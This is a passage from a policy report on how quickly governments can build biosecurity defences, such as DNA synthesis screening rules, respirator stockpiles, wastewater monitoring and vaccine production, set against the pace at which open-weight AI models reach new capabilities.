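Screening DNA orders is one of the least controversial defences, so it is an easy test of how fast governments can move. Suppliers check whether an order matches a sequence of concern and whether the customer is legitimate. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed it.

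Even so, the rules have come slowly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American practice back to a 2002 experiment that showed gene synthesis is dual-use, and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps. Companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s and used it voluntarily.

The White House ordered a revision of the federal screening framework in May 2025. It issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline, and the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains.

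The policy is much stronger than the framework it replaces. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, replacing a patchwork of suppliers' own assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

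The policy covers private laboratories, companies and individuals only if they take federal research money, and a later administration could revise it. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*.

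A law could apply screening rules to the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Senate on 29 January 2026 and announced it on 4 February. The bill would require the Commerce Department to issue screening rules within a year of enactment and review them at least every two years. The department would also audit suppliers and test them at random intervals, and a company that broke the rules could be fined up to $750,000.

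The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to merge the bill with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and to pass the combined version early in the next Congress. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce the text.

If a company had announced a dangerous new capability on the day the senators introduced their bill, an open-weight model lagging by four to eight months would have matched it between late May and late September 2026, before either chamber had passed anything. If Congress enacts a new version by the end of March 2027 and the Commerce Department meets its deadline, the rules will arrive in March 2028, 26 months after the first bill.

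Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, says that screening has a rare combination of bipartisan and industry support, but still counts congressional gridlock among the main obstacles. More contested measures, such as limits on open-weight models, would probably take longer. Hopkins also suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States.

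*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets two goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

The bill has one feature suited to a fast-moving threat, an expedited procedure that would let officials provisionally add a sequence of concern to the list without waiting for the next full review. Legal authority, auditors and technical standards have to come first, and creating them is slow. Once they exist, officials can respond to a new capability within the buffer.

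### Equipment, disease monitoring and vaccines

Protective equipment is probably the quickest of the other defences to obtain. In normal times a government with the money can buy respirators within months, but during an outbreak every country wants them at once. Maintaining a stockpile between outbreaks is harder. The United States distributed about 85 million respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived more than ten years later.

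Disease monitoring takes longer to build because it needs laboratories, trained staff and agreements to share data. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began a national wastewater testing system in September 2020. It took two to three years to grow to well over a thousand sites, even with emergency funding and strong public interest. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test of existing monitoring and argues for systems that run continuously.

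Developers cannot finish a vaccine against a new virus until they know what the virus is, which may be only after people fall ill. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. The first volunteers received an experimental vaccine in March, and Britain authorised a fully tested one in early December, about eleven months after the genome was published. That was exceptionally fast, and it depended on years of earlier research into related viruses.

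A better AI model would mainly shorten the vaccine design stage, which took the least time in 2020. Trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining time. Governments can use an adaptation buffer to prepare for those stages by paying for spare factory capacity, arranging trial networks in advance and funding vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. The 100 Days Mission, an international effort, aims to have vaccines ready for initial use within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat.

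The table compares these lead times with a lag of four to eight months. The head start is the time between when the work would have to begin and when the capability appears at the frontier, assuming that an attacker needs no preparation time and that defenders learn of the capability at once.

| Measure | Lead time | Head start needed | Helps in natural outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US screening policy for federal grantees | 29 months | 21 to 25 months | Little |
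| Screening law for the whole US market | At least 26 months, if enacted by March 2027 | 18 to 22 months | Little |
| Respirator stockpile | Months, once the money is available | Possibly none | Yes |
| National wastewater monitoring | 2 to 3 years | 16 to 32 months | Yes |
| Vaccine against a new virus | About 11 months in 2020, from the publication of the genome | Factories and trial networks must already exist | Yes |

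Only the stockpile plausibly fits within the buffer, and only if a government has already set aside the money. The other measures have to begin while the capability is still only forecast, because a government that waits for an uplift trial to show a clear effect will start most of them too late.

Defences also depend on each other. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when New York's airports reopened fairly quickly but flights remained delayed because staff could not get to work. Similarly, a vaccine stockpile is of little use without nurses to give the shots, and those nurses need respirators.

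### Measures worth having without AI

Planners can avoid part of the evidence dilemma by choosing measures that would be worth their cost even if AI added nothing to the threat. Early detection, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production also reduce deaths from natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents.

Screening DNA orders doesn't protect against natural outbreaks, because a natural virus doesn't come from a DNA supplier. Its value depends on how likely people are to attempt misuse, with or without AI. Screening is cheap enough to justify even if that risk is fairly small, but it should not displace other measures. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and called for more investment in vaccines and hospital readiness.

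RAND also presents public health preparedness as a deterrent, because an attack that doctors would quickly contain is less attractive. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues base a whole strategy on the same idea and include a chapter on tracing an attack to its source. Deterrence probably works best on states and organised groups, which have something to lose and can judge a country's defences, whereas a lone attacker may know nothing about a hospital's stockpile.

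Preparing for natural outbreaks does not fully prepare a country for deliberate ones. An attacker can choose the time and place, release an agent in several cities, or pick one for which no vaccine exists, and a plan based only on past epidemics could miss these possibilities. Monitoring that can detect an unfamiliar agent and equipment that works against any airborne disease are therefore better investments than a large stockpile of one drug.

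This strategy's greatest weakness is that governments had good reasons to do most of it before capable AI existed, and often didn't. Bengio and colleagues point out that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each organisation has an incentive to leave the cost to others. Industry-linked programmes have so far announced tens of millions of dollars, which is little compared with the roughly $100 billion a year at which GovAI values the additional deaths in its main scenario. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government has a poor record on all of these. They still prefer it because a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat a strategy of restricting access, leaving a country that had neglected its other defences with little protection.
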